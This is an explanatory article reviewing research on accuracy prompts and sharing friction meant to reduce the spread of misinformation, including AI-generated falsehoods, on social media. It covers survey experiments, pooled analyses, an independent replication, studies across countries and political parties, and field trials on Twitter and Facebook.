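# Accuracy Prompts and Sharing Friction Against AI-Generated Misinformation

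## Why people share false posts and what prompts and friction try to change

Accuracy prompts and sharing friction are two ways for a social media platform to slow the spread of misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not the person posting it means to deceive. An accuracy prompt is a message or question that makes people think about accuracy before they decide what to share, without telling them which posts are false. For example, someone scrolling through a feed might see one unrelated headline with the question "How accurate is this?" and then keep scrolling. Sharing friction is any added step, delay or limit that makes sharing a post slower or harder, such as a second button reading "Share anyway?" or a messaging app's rule that users can forward a message to only five chats at a time.

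Accuracy prompts and sharing friction can both be content-neutral, meaning that a platform can apply them without first judging whether a particular post is false, unlike a warning on a fact-checked post. This makes them attractive against AI-generated falsehoods, which are misinformation whose text, image, audio or video someone made with generative AI. A platform can put a reminder or an obstacle in front of the share button without having to detect the AI, but it still has to explain how that would affect the spread of falsehoods. Psychologists built the case for prompts on headlines that mostly predate today's generative AI, so whether it applies to AI-generated falsehoods depends on why people share false posts.

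### Judging a post and sharing it

For *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues recruited 1,015 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All used Facebook or Twitter and said they would consider sharing political content. Each saw 36 news items from social media, with headline, opening sentence and picture. Half the items were true and half were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. Each half had equal numbers of items favorable to Democrats and to Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing it.

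Participants who judged accuracy rated true headlines as accurate more often than false ones, by 55.9 percentage points. In the group asked about sharing, the gap between true and false headlines was 5.9 points. Political alignment affected sharing more than accuracy ratings. A headline that suited the participant's party gained 19.3 points in sharing and 10.1 points in accuracy ratings. For example, one false headline announced the arrest of more than 500 "Migrant Caravaners" with suicide vests. Of the Republicans asked about accuracy, 15.7% rated it accurate, while 51.1% of those asked about sharing said they would consider sharing it.

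Two terms from this experiment recur throughout the literature. A sharing intention is what a survey participant says they would share, not what users actually share. Sharing discernment is the sharing rate for true posts minus the rate for false posts, which was 5.9 points in this experiment.

When asked how important it was to share only accurate news, the same participants most often answered "extremely important". In a separate survey of 401 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, respondents ranked accuracy above whether a post was surprising, interesting, funny or politically congenial. People may overstate how much they value truth when a researcher asks, so these answers should be discounted somewhat. But the gap between judging headlines and sharing them does not depend on these answers, and *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, a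 2020 follow-up by members of the same team, found it again with headlines about the pandemic.

### The inattention account

Pennycook and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call inattention. People care about accuracy more than about most other qualities of a post, but a feed draws their attention to other concerns, such as pleasing followers or showing which side they are on. They then decide what to share based on those concerns rather than on accuracy. On this account, many people share falsehoods that they neither believe nor would defend.

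The formal version treats the decision to share as a sum of separate considerations, counting only those under the user's "attentional spotlight". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user gives accuracy a weight of 3 and politics a weight of 2, and sees a post that is plainly false (−1 on accuracy) but good for their party (+1 on politics). If the user considers both, the total is −3 + 2 = −1, and they scroll past. If they consider only politics, the total is +2, and they share. The user's values are the same in both cases. A prompt is meant to bring accuracy back into the sum.

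To estimate how much false sharing comes from inattention, Pennycook and colleagues surveyed another 710 Americans and based the main result on the 398 who said they would share political content. A control group only said how likely they were to share each of 24 headlines. The other group rated each headline's accuracy immediately before answering the sharing question, which rules out inattention by design. If the control group shares false headlines at rate C and the rating group at rate T, inattention accounts for (C − T)/C of the false sharing. The researchers attributed the rest to confusion when participants had rated the headline accurate, and to a preference for sharing it regardless when they had rated it inaccurate. They estimated that inattention accounted for 51.2% of false sharing, confusion for 33.1% and preference for 15.8%.

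The 51.2% attributed to inattention is best read as an upper limit. Its confidence interval runs from 38.4% to 62.0%, and it was not significantly larger than the share attributed to confusion. No platform will make users rate every post before sharing it. Participants who have just marked a headline false may also hold back from sharing it merely to look consistent, which the calculation counts as corrected inattention.

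### Rival accounts

The best-known rival explanation is partisan hostility. In *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*, Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021) studied what 2,300 American Twitter users shared and concluded that people share political fake news mainly because they dislike the other party and find the story useful against it. According to Brookings' summary of the study, *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, partisans of both parties look for material to denigrate their opponents. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also accepts that extreme partisans may spread clearly false claims to help their own side. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*,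 Marie and Petersen (2025) found that people share more partisan news when they think their audience agrees with them.

If people share false posts mainly out of hostility, a prompt should do little, and least of all for committed partisans, because sharers have already decided that accuracy matters less than winning. The pooled evidence does not support the strong form of that prediction. Martel, Rathje and colleagues, a team that included supporters of both views, jointly analysed 21 experiments and found that prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives under all 70 statistical models.

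Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, tested both hostility and inattention in a single experiment. In May 2021, participants played a money game with a supposed member of the opposing party, who allotted them either $8 or nothing in each of two rounds. The opponent was fictitious, and software chose the amount at random. Half the participants, also chosen at random, then judged the accuracy of one headline, which served as the accuracy prompt. Finally, everyone rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share a set of true and false headlines from the 2020 election period. The analysis covered 785 people who used Facebook or Twitter and shared political news. An earlier manuscript by Calianos, Seo and colleagues gives the full design.

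The generous opponent made participants less hostile to the other party but did not measurably change their sharing. The estimates showed slight increases in sharing of both true headlines (0.109 points) and false ones (0.117). The prompt raised discernment by 0.140 points, with roughly half the gain from more sharing of true headlines and half from less sharing of false ones.

This result gives only weak support to the inattention explanation. The 0.140 was significant only before the team corrected for the number of tests they ran. It also disappeared in the broader sample they had originally planned to analyse, which included people who never share political news. The null result on hostility is also weak evidence, because the game shifted feelings towards the other party's supporters by only 4.7 points, compared with 14.3 in an earlier study that used the same game. So a small reduction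 in partisan hostility doesn't reduce false sharing, but the effect of a large reduction is still unknown.

Outrage is closely related to hostility, but it is harder to tell why people share false posts that provoke it. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, compared posts from untrustworthy and trustworthy news sources on more than one platform. Untrustworthy sources provoked more outrage, and users were more willing to share outrageous misinformation without reading it first. McLoughlin and colleagues infer that interventions may be less effective against such posts if they assume people want to share accurate news. But a researcher quoted in Northwestern University's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* (2024) interpreted the pattern as a sign that people were paying less attention to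 accuracy. If so, accuracy prompts could still help.

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, attribute the sharing of misinformation to habit. Likes and comments reward sharing, and after enough repetition, seeing a headline above a share button is enough to trigger a click. They measured habit by how far people agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do without thinking". In a survey of 200 people, the 15% with the strongest habits made 37% of the false shares. In a survey of 839, the figure was 39%, or 30% when they measured habit by past sharing frequency. If sharing is habitual, prompts should fade quickly and do least for the people who share most. Friction should have a better chance of working than prompts because an extra step interrupts the routine. Ceylan and colleagues suggest removing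 single-click sharing, at least for the posts most likely to be false.

Their second survey seems to test the prediction about prompts. Half the participants rated the accuracy of all 16 headlines before choosing what to share, and overall this cut false sharing from 13% to 9% with little change in true sharing. Ceylan and colleagues concluded that rating accuracy first helped "but not among the most habitual users". Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 review from a project that rechecks published psychology, showed that this does not follow. The statistical test detected no difference between the gains of people with stronger and weaker habits, which is also what would happen if everyone had gained equally. In Ceylan and colleagues' own chart, strong-habit participants shared 30% of false headlines without the ratings and 22% with them.

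The chart is weak evidence because its figures are model predictions that miss the raw averages for participants with strong habits by 15 to 24 points, and the survey had no checks for inattentive respondents. Ceylan and colleagues rejected most of the criticism and said they had replicated the results many times. The safe reading is that a minority of users share a disproportionate number of false posts, and that nobody has shown with these data that prompts fail on those users.

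Ceylan and colleagues also gave some of their 601 participants points over 80 rounds for sharing true headlines and for not sharing false ones. After the points stopped, those participants shared 66% of true headlines, compared with 40% in an untrained control group, but both groups shared 24% of false headlines. Discernment was higher in the trained group only because they shared more true headlines, so anyone who wants to reduce the sharing of falsehoods needs to look at the false sharing rate separately.

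People readily admit to sharing posts for entertainment. In *No one is immune to misinformation*, a survey of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, respondents explained why they had shared items whose truth they doubted. About 37% said the item seemed interesting, 12.4% said it was entertaining, and 38.3% said they wanted a second opinion on whether it was true. An accuracy prompt should help people who were distracted by a good story, which fits the inattention account, but not those who knowingly share a fake as a joke. It also wouldn't help people seeking a second opinion, because they were already thinking about accuracy when they shared.

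The remaining explanation is sincere belief, which matters most for convincing fakes. It is the 33.1% that Pennycook and colleagues call confusion. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, an experiment with Chinese readers, found that participants were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged that particular claim as true. A prompt should have no effect on this kind of sharing, because the reader thinks about accuracy, concludes that the post is accurate, and shares it.

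### How a false post reaches people

Readers see a post because another user shared it or because the platform's recommendation system chose it. Prompts and friction target the decision to share without changing the recommendation system.

A small drop in how often people reshare a post can cause a larger drop in its total shares. A post's reshare rate is the average number of further shares that each share produces. At a constant rate of 0.8, one share leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 shares in all. Reducing the rate by 10%, to 0.72, cuts the total by 29%, to about 3.6. Pennycook and colleagues found this kind of amplification when they simulated prompts on several types of network.

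Recommendation algorithms reduce the benefit of prompts and friction. Platforms rank posts by engagement, which Ceylan and colleagues list as likes, comments, shares and followers, so fewer shares should also mean fewer recommendations for a false post. But angry comments count as engagement too, and neither tool targets them. In the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the outrage study, *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), the legal scholar Kate Klonick and coauthors point out that algorithms may rank an article higher even when users are outraged that it is false. William Brady, another coauthor, told Northwestern University that "both algorithms and human psychology are to blame".

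The proportion of views that come from shares rather than recommendations therefore limits what either tool can do. If 30% of a false post's views come through shares and a prompt removes a tenth of those views, total views fall by 3%, not counting any further change caused by the effect on the post's ranking.

### What a prompt needs in order to work

A prompt can stop a false post from spreading only if the reader can tell that the post is false, cares whether it is true, and is the one spreading it.

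Perceived accuracy is how true a post seems to readers who are asked to judge it. In three further survey experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, prompts cut sharing most for the headlines that looked least accurate to other readers (the correlations between perceived accuracy and the effect of the prompt were 0.71, 0.67 and 0.61). The false headlines came from Snopes, and many were outlandish. Sharing an AI-generated falsehood that still seems true on reflection belongs with the 33.1% of false sharing that came from confusion, which a prompt can't prevent.

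Accuracy prompts rely on people already caring about accuracy. In both the surveys by Pennycook and colleagues and the Dartmouth experiment, participants who had seen a prompt did not rate accurate sharing as more important than other participants did. The Dartmouth team also measured "Need for Chaos", a wish to see the political system torn down. The prompt raised discernment by 0.319 points in the third of participants who scored lowest on this measure and had no detectable effect in the highest third. That difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so it is at most suggestive.

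Finally, accuracy prompts work only if a person is deciding whether to share the post. Reminders don't affect recommendation systems or automated accounts that post without anyone reading. Friction needs only this last condition, because a delay or a limit slows both people who believe the post and people who don't care whether it is true. However, content-neutral friction also slows true posts.

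## Choosing an accuracy prompt and estimating its effect from survey experiments

A platform that uses an accuracy prompt has to choose its wording and needs a rough estimate of how much false sharing it will prevent. Most of the evidence on both comes from survey experiments with one basic design. Social media users see either a prompt or nothing, then 20 to 30 true and false headlines laid out like Facebook posts, and say whether they would share each one. Researchers randomly assign who sees the prompt, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the prompt if it is too large to be due to chance.

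### What users see

Researchers have most often tested a prompt that asks people to rate the accuracy of one unrelated (neutral) headline. The prompt is meant only to make people think about accuracy, so their rating doesn't need to be correct.

Three other kinds of accuracy prompt also appear once, before people start deciding what to share. A platform can ask users how important it is to them that they share only accurate news. It can show them brief tips for spotting false news, and researchers usually borrow four that Facebook wrote, including advice to pay attention to the source. Or it can state a norm, for example that more than 80% of survey respondents think accuracy is important. Psychologists call this a descriptive norm because it reports what other people do or think, while an injunctive norm reports what they approve or disapprove of.

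Capraro and Celadin (2022), in *I Think This News Is Accurate*, put the prompt in the share button by adding the words "I think this news is accurate", so anyone who pressed it also said the post was accurate. Users see this prompt on every post they might share rather than once at the start. Asking people to explain why a headline is true or false also draws their attention to accuracy, but it counts as friction because it adds work to each share.

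### Which kind works best

Epstein, Berinsky and colleagues (2021), in *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*, compared every kind of prompt except the share button. In April and May 2020 they showed 20 COVID-19 headlines, half of them true, to 9,070 Americans matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. In the first wave, participants who saw no prompt were willing to share 54.1% of the true headlines and 48.3% of the false ones, a discernment of 5.8 percentage points.

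Rating one headline, answering the importance question and reading the tips each raised discernment by about 3 points. Rating eight headlines, with feedback on each answer, raised it by about 6 points. Discernment rose because sharing of false headlines fell, while sharing of true headlines did not detectably change. Two versions of the norm had no detectable effect by themselves, including one that added that Democrats and Republicans agreed. Combining the norm with the importance question raised discernment more than the question alone, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

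Epstein and colleagues concluded from the near-tie that the reminder itself seems to produce the effect. Tips also teach people something, and the importance question also commits them to a position, but neither prompt beat asking for a single rating. A platform can therefore choose among the three on practical grounds, such as how much room they take up. The team suggested rotating several prompts so that users don't learn to ignore them.

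The evidence on norms is more mixed than this one null result suggests. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* cites an experiment by Andı and Akesson in which a stated norm reduced the sharing of false articles, and one by Gimpel and colleagues in which a descriptive norm without an injunctive one did not significantly increase the flagging of misinformation.

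Changing the share button had larger effects. Capraro and Celadin ran four experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 372 to 558 Americans in each. In the most informative one, 550 participants scrolled through 24 headlines with a like button and a share button under each. With an ordinary share button, they shared about 25% of the false headlines and 31% of the true ones. A button reading "Think if this news is accurate" cut false sharing to about 15% and did not change true sharing. A button that made people vouch for the post cut false sharing to about 12% and raised true sharing to about 37%, although this rise narrowly missed statistical significance. In the other three experiments, the vouching button lowered false sharing by 7 to 9 percentage points and raised true sharing by 5 to 16.

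Capraro and Celadin argue that vouching makes people consider each decision more carefully, and they tested this with a formula for the chance that someone shares a post:

P(share) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(U − μ)))

U is the post's value to the user, assumed to be 1 for a true headline and 0 for a false one. θ is how steeply sharing rises with value, and μ is the value at which the user is equally likely to share or not. A perfectly careful user would share everything of positive value and nothing else, which corresponds to a very large θ and a μ of zero. In the experiment just described, θ was 0.92 with the "think" button and 1.50 with the vouching button, while μ fell from 1.87 to 1.35, as predicted.

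The test is weaker than it looks because there are only two kinds of headline. The formula has two adjustable numbers and two sharing rates to match, so it fits perfectly whatever people were thinking. A button that raises true sharing and lowers false sharing will almost automatically give a higher θ and a lower μ. The result could also arise because participants read the button as a question about accuracy and answered it. People's accuracy judgments separate true from false headlines much better than their sharing decisions do, so this alone would widen the gap between true and false sharing. It is unclear whether the button would have the same effect on a real platform, where friends see the post.

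The button also makes sense only on news, so the platform has to recognise news headlines, and it leaves no honest option for someone sharing a story because it is funny. Capraro and Celadin suggest testing other labels, such as "I think this news is amusing". Their false headlines came from three websites known for fabricating stories. Some contradicted everyday experience, and the results held without those, but they may not carry over to falsehoods that look ordinary.

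Comparing effects across separate experiments is risky because each uses its own headlines and participants. *Combating misinformation* avoids this problem by testing nine interventions in an identical setting on 33,233 people in the United States. It drew on a field that includes accuracy prompts, tips, debunking and inoculation, which warns people about manipulation before they encounter it. The headlines covered health and politics, and some were misleading rather than plainly false. A wide variety of the interventions improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. This fits the near-tie in the COVID-19 survey and gives a platform little reason to wait for one ideal wording.

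### The pooled estimate

In 2022 two members of Pennycook's team pooled all 20 experiments of this type that their group had run on Americans between 2017 and 2020, whatever the result, for a total of 26,863 participants. They rescaled every answer to run from 0 (lowest possible willingness to share) to 1 (highest), then averaged the answers.

| | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment (true minus false) |
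|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |
| Change | −0.032 | +0.008 | +0.040 |

Four-fifths of the gain in discernment comes from people sharing fewer false headlines. The small rise for true headlines was not statistically significant.

In this analysis, the prompt improved discernment by 72% and reduced false sharing by 10%. (Dividing the changes in the table by the row above gives 73% and 9%. The published figures differ slightly because the researchers pooled each effect separately.) The two changes are similar in size, 0.040 and 0.032, but the percentages differ because the starting points do. Without a prompt, participants were almost as willing to share false headlines as true ones, so discernment started at just 0.055 and a modest gain became a large percentage. Had discernment started at 0.200, the same gain of 0.040 would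 be a 20% improvement, with the same reduction in false sharing.

Anyone judging a claim that prompts "improve the quality of sharing by 72%" should therefore ask what happened to false sharing. It fell by about 10%, which is the more useful number for estimating how far a false post will travel. The effect on false sharing also showed no significant variation across the 20 experiments, whereas 78.5% of the variation in the effect on discernment was beyond what chance would explain. Discernment is still worth reporting, because a prompt that made people share less of everything would also cut false sharing.

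The size of the effect depended on how much prompting people received:

| Prompt | Gain in discernment | Fall in false sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one headline, nothing else | 0.034 | 0.027 (8%) |
| Prompts without a rating task | 0.039 | 0.039 (11%) |
| Rating a headline plus further ratings or another prompt | 0.054 | 0.048 (16.5%) |

Stacking prompts in this way reduced the sharing of false headlines roughly twice as much as a single rating did. The comparison is imperfect because the stacked prompts came from a partly different set of experiments, in which people were less willing to share false headlines to begin with. But Epstein and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single COVID-19 survey, where eight ratings with feedback worked about twice as well as one rating.

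Stacking prompts within a ten-minute survey also differs from showing them to the same users for months. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, nudges appear to lose their effect as people see more of them, although nobody knows whether every type does.

### What a pool of one group's studies can't settle

By pooling their own work, the researchers could include unpublished failures. A review of published studies tends to overstate effects because journals prefer positive results. The researchers also ran the same analysis on every experiment, so they could not pick the most flattering analysis for each one.

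Pooling would not remove a flaw shared by the experiments, though. All 20 were online surveys of Americans, and most used headlines chosen by the same method from fact-checking sites and mainstream outlets. The researchers left out 12 other experiments because five had participants from other countries, four made people rate every headline, two ran on an unfinished imitation of a social media feed, and one lacked fact-checkers' ratings. These are sensible reasons, and the researchers settled the rules before pooling, but they did not register the plan publicly. Both researchers had received research funding from Google, and one had also received it from Meta.

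The effect also depends on the participants. The prompts worked better on Mechanical Turk, whose workers tend to read carefully, than in samples built to resemble the population, where the gain in discernment was 0.030. Eight experiments included attention checks throughout the survey. The third of participants who failed most of them showed almost no benefit (0.007), compared with 0.039 for everyone else. The checks came after the prompt, so this comparison is not strictly randomised. But people scrolling through a feed are probably more like the participants who failed the checks, so a platform should expect a smaller effect.

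In the eight experiments that recorded the order of the headlines, the prompt's gain in discernment was 0.065 over the first four headlines and 0.045 over the rest. The effect lasted through a session of 20 to 30 headlines, but these results don't show whether it lasts until the next day.

### The independent replication

Sceptical psychologists ran the main check from outside the group. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the 2020 pandemic experiment by Pennycook's team, in which participants rated one neutral headline and then said how likely they were to share 30 headlines about COVID-19. The replication was part of a programme that tests published social science findings, and it followed rules fixed in advance. The researchers would first recruit enough people to detect an effect three-quarters the size of the original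 and, if they found none, add enough to detect one half the size.

Among the first 701 participants, the gain in discernment was 0.005 on the same 0-to-1 scale, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.016 to 0.026). With another 882 participants added, the gain for the whole sample was 0.015 and statistically significant (p = 0.017).

Under the rules, the prompt had two chances to succeed, with no stricter threshold for the second. The simplest correction is to halve the usual cut-off of 0.05 to 0.025. The p-value of 0.017 would pass, but the same regression in another software package gave 0.026, and a simpler comparison of each participant's average gave 0.044, both too high. The effect is probably real but so small that a study of 1,583 people can barely detect it.

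In the replication, discernment in the prompted group was 1.4 times that of the control group, compared with 2.8 times in the original. The prompted groups in the two studies reached the same discernment (0.14 in standardised units), but the control group's discernment was 0.05 in the original and 0.10 in the replication, perhaps because people had become warier of pandemic rumours by then. As with the 72%, the ratio mostly reflects baseline discernment.

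The prompt looks more effective when judged by false sharing. Willingness to share false headlines fell from 3.04 to 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 6, a cut of about 7% if the bottom of the scale counts as zero. The pooled analysis found a similar cut of 8% for the same prompt. Willingness to share true headlines also fell, from 3.23 to 3.15, though not significantly, which is why discernment rose so little. Some of the fall in false sharing may therefore reflect a general reluctance to share. The 7% estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%.

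Roozenbeek and colleagues also pointed out that the original study's registered prediction was that the prompt would reduce false sharing, but the study instead found an increase in true sharing. The published paper did not mention the change. The replication and later experiments by the original team support the registered prediction better than the original study did.

In the replication, participants who passed all three attention checks showed no detectable benefit (0.0065), whereas in the pooled analysis attentive participants benefited most. The differences between attention levels in the replication were not significant, so this discrepancy could easily be noise. Roozenbeek and colleagues also saw signs that the effect was concentrated in the first few headlines, which is consistent with the early peak in the pooled data. When the original team added the replication to their 20 experiments,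 the overall estimate hardly changed.

### Other countries

Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested the prompt outside the United States in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*. They recruited 34,286 social media users in countries including India, Nigeria, Brazil, Egypt, Russia and the United Kingdom. Each participant saw 20 COVID-19 headlines, half of them false. One group judged the headlines' accuracy, and the other three said which they would share. Of those three, one group first rated a neutral headline and another first read four tips.

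On average, the prompt improved discernment about twice as much as the tips did (0.171 against 0.076 on the team's scale), mainly by reducing false sharing. But the prompt's effect varied significantly between countries, whereas the effect of the tips did not. The researchers attribute this variation to the gap between what people judge accurate and what they share, which is small where many people believe the falsehoods. Participants in India, for example, rated false claims as accurate more than twice as much as participants in the United Kingdom. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* more bluntly describes the prompt as ineffective in countries where people professed more belief in misinformation.

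The main evidence for this explanation is a correlation of 0.76 across the 16 countries between the size of that gap and the size of the prompt's effect. Part of this correlation comes from how the two are calculated. The gap is accuracy discernment minus unprompted sharing discernment, and the prompt's effect is prompted sharing discernment minus the same unprompted figure. If a country's control group had unusually low sharing discernment by chance, both would be larger. The same problem affects the pooled analysis, which found larger effects in experiments where unprompted discernment was lower. The explanation is still plausible, because prompts also reduced sharing most for the headlines that other participants thought least accurate, and that comparison does not have this flaw.

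Participants in every country rated the tips as more helpful than the prompt, although the prompt worked better on average. Of those who saw the tips, 97.0% felt neutral or positive about them, compared with 84.2% for the prompt. The tips might also work better in practice than in the survey, which did not show where headlines came from, because one of the tips was to check the source. For a platform with many users in places where false claims are widely believed, the tips look like the safer but less effective choice.

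A separate team found that social media users in Kenya and Nigeria also shared more discerningly after tips or an accuracy prompt. These results make it unlikely that prompts work only in the United States, but they don't show that the effect would be the same size elsewhere. The 16-country samples matched each country's population only on age and sex and were often better educated, and all the headlines were about one topic that dominated the news everywhere.

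### Do prompts work on Republicans?

In American studies, conservatives share more misinformation than liberals, so a prompt that failed on conservatives would be of limited use in the United States. The replication by Roozenbeek and colleagues seemed to show this failure. Discernment rose significantly among Democrats (0.020) but not among Republicans (0.008). The gap was wider between people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 (0.004) and people who had not (0.023).

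A significant effect in one group but not in the other doesn't prove that the effect differs between them. The replication had about 1,100 Democrats and fewer than 500 Republicans, so it was much less able to detect an effect in Republicans. When the researchers tested the difference directly, it was not significant by party (p = 0.28) or by Trump vote (p = 0.08).

In 2022 a group led by Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the replication, wrote to the journal that had published the original experiment, arguing that prompts had "little to no effect" on conservatives. In the pooled analysis, however, the effect did not differ significantly by party in the samples that resembled the population. On Mechanical Turk the prompts worked for Republicans, but less well than for Democrats. Republicans on that site are an odd group to generalise from, because without a prompt they shared as discerningly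 as Democrats, unlike Republicans elsewhere.

The two sides then tested the question together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel et al., 2024), which used data from 27,828 participants. Its 70 models varied in the definition of a Republican or conservative, the rules for excluding participants and the type of prompt, so that neither side could pick only the combination that favored its position.

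Republicans and conservatives benefited from the prompts in every model, but significantly less than Democrats in half of them. The difference was clearest for the prompt that asks people to rate one headline, which van der Linden's side had named in advance as the critical test. False sharing fell by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats, depending on the analysis (Fleischman, 2024, *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*). Pennycook told Fleischman that the teams agreed there was a clear effect among Republicans but never agreed on whether it was smaller than among Democrats.

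This evidence contradicts the claim that prompts have no effect on Republicans, but the claim that they have a smaller effect is harder to dismiss than Pennycook's comment suggests. The 70 models reuse the same data, so they are much weaker evidence for or against a party difference than 70 separate studies would be. But if party made no difference, we would expect far fewer than half of the models to show one. A platform should plan on a somewhat smaller percentage reduction among Republicans.

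A prompt can prevent more false shares in the group where its percentage effect is smaller, if that group shares more false posts to begin with. For example, with invented numbers, if Republicans would share 40 of every 100 false posts and a prompt cuts this by 8%, it prevents 3.2 shares. If Democrats would share 25 and the prompt cuts this by 12%, it prevents 3.

The doubts are stronger for people further from the political centre. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites research in which accuracy nudges had no effect on a sample of US conservatives and Spanish far-right voters, and it lists other failed or mixed replications. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek co-wrote it, so it is not a neutral source on this dispute, but the joint study of Americans could not settle the Spanish result at least.

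### Feeds with less misinformation in them

Half of the headlines in most of these surveys are false, whereas misinformation makes up a small part of what people see on social media. Participants who see many false headlines may start checking for them without any prompt, or may become suspicious of everything. Real feeds also contain holiday photos and jokes, which could make an accuracy reminder easier to forget.

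*Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024) tested an accuracy prompt on 1,387 people in simulated feeds. Misinformation made up 50%, 20% or 12.5% of the posts, and the rest were true news and ordinary social posts. The prompt improved sharing discernment in the feeds with less misinformation. This removes one reason to suspect that the survey results are an artefact.

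The prompt was unusually forceful, however. Participants read a paragraph explaining that spreading misinformation is widely considered wrong and that more than 80% of US adults think it very important to share only accurate content. The paragraph also asked them to consider accuracy, and they then rated a false headline, "Newborn becomes first to be named an emoji". The researchers made the prompt explicit because subtler prompts usually have such small effects that differences between the feeds would have been hard to detect. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the norm, and it doesn't show that a one-line question would work as well.

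The pooled figures also imply different effects for a platform depending on how much of its content is misinformation. If the willingness scores are read as probabilities, then in a survey where half the headlines are false, a prompt lowers the proportion of shared headlines that are false from 46% to 43% and reduces total sharing by about 3%. In a feed with 12.5% misinformation, the same scores imply that this proportion falls from 11.0% to 9.8%, while total sharing rises by just under 1%. That rise depends on the non-significant increase for true headlines. If true sharing doesn't change, total sharing falls by about 1%, so a prompt of this kind should reduce a platform's engagement very little.

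## Correcting the estimate with field trials on Facebook and Twitter

The surveys estimated that accuracy prompts cut false sharing by about 10%, but they measured only people's intentions to share. Field trials record what people post after seeing prompts on a real platform. These trials have found cuts of roughly 3% to 6% among people who already share misinformation, and the effect apparently lasts only while the prompts continue.

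### Why sharing intentions overstate the effect

Pennycook and colleagues defend the use of sharing intentions by citing earlier work in which the headlines that survey participants said they would share were also the ones people shared most on social media. That correlation shows that surveys rank headlines well, but it doesn't show how much people share, because it would be just as strong if everyone overstated their sharing tenfold.

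Some of the shares a prompt removes in a survey would never have happened. Someone who ticks "slightly likely" may have had no intention of sharing the post, and a light reminder probably shifts such half-hearted answers most easily. This can distort the estimated percentage cut in sharing, whereas overstatement alone would not if prompted and unprompted participants overstated by the same proportion.

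*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons to expect smaller effects on a platform than in a survey. Platform users can scroll past a prompt that every survey participant would see. Researchers also have to estimate which posts are false, instead of choosing headlines that fact-checkers have already rated. Finally, one user's decision changes what other users see.

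These reasons affect the estimate differently. If users ignore a prompt, it actually prevents fewer false shares, and the estimate should come down. If researchers misclassify posts, or if the prompted users' restraint also reduces sharing in the control group, the trial understates a real benefit. The gap between the survey and field results probably reflects both a smaller real effect and understatement in the trials, and nobody has separated the two.

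### One private message on Twitter

Pennycook and colleagues ran the first trial on a real platform as the last study in their 2021 paper. They identified 136,379 Twitter accounts that had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Twitter let an account send private messages only to its followers, so the team created accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot" and followed the users, about 8% of whom followed back. After screening out likely bots and people who posted little or no news, the team had 5,379 users.

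Each user received one message that thanked them for following and asked how accurate a non-political headline was. The team didn't expect many replies and hoped only that people would read the question. They randomly assigned the day each user got the message, then compared what newly messaged users shared over the next 24 hours with what users still waiting for a message shared on the same day.

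The team scored each news link by the trust rating that fact-checkers had given the site, from 0 to 1. Infowars scored 0.02, Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and the New York Times 0.93. Before the message, the users' links averaged 0.34. The message raised the average by 0.007, or 2.1%. The team estimated an increase of 4.8% on days when users would have shared news links anyway. The improvement came from retweets without comment, which made up 72.4% of the posts. Posts with users' own comments did not detectably improve. This fits the inattention account, because people presumably think less about a post when they share it with a single click.

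The paper also reports that discernment was 2.8 times higher after the message. As with the survey ratios, this figure is large mainly because discernment started close to zero. Before the message, these users shared almost as many links to misleading sites as to mainstream ones. The message widened that gap by 0.059 links per user per day, or about one link a day for every 17 users.

The evidence for even this small effect has a weakness. The team preregistered only the last two of the trial's three waves, with a different plan for each. The planned analyses left out days on which a user shared no rated links, which were more than half of all days. Because the message could affect whether someone posted, the team later realised that none of these analyses gave a valid estimate. It instead ran 192 analyses with different reasonable choices, of which 82.3% found a significant benefit. The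 result therefore doesn't depend on a single choice of analysis, but all 192 analyses use the same users and days.

### Meta's trial on Facebook

Lin and colleagues report two much larger trials that delivered the prompts through paid ads. Meta researchers ran the Facebook trial, and an academic team that included Pennycook ran the Twitter trial. Lin and colleagues report no preregistration for the Facebook trial. Their paper was apparently still unpublished in April 2026, when *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cited it as a preprint.

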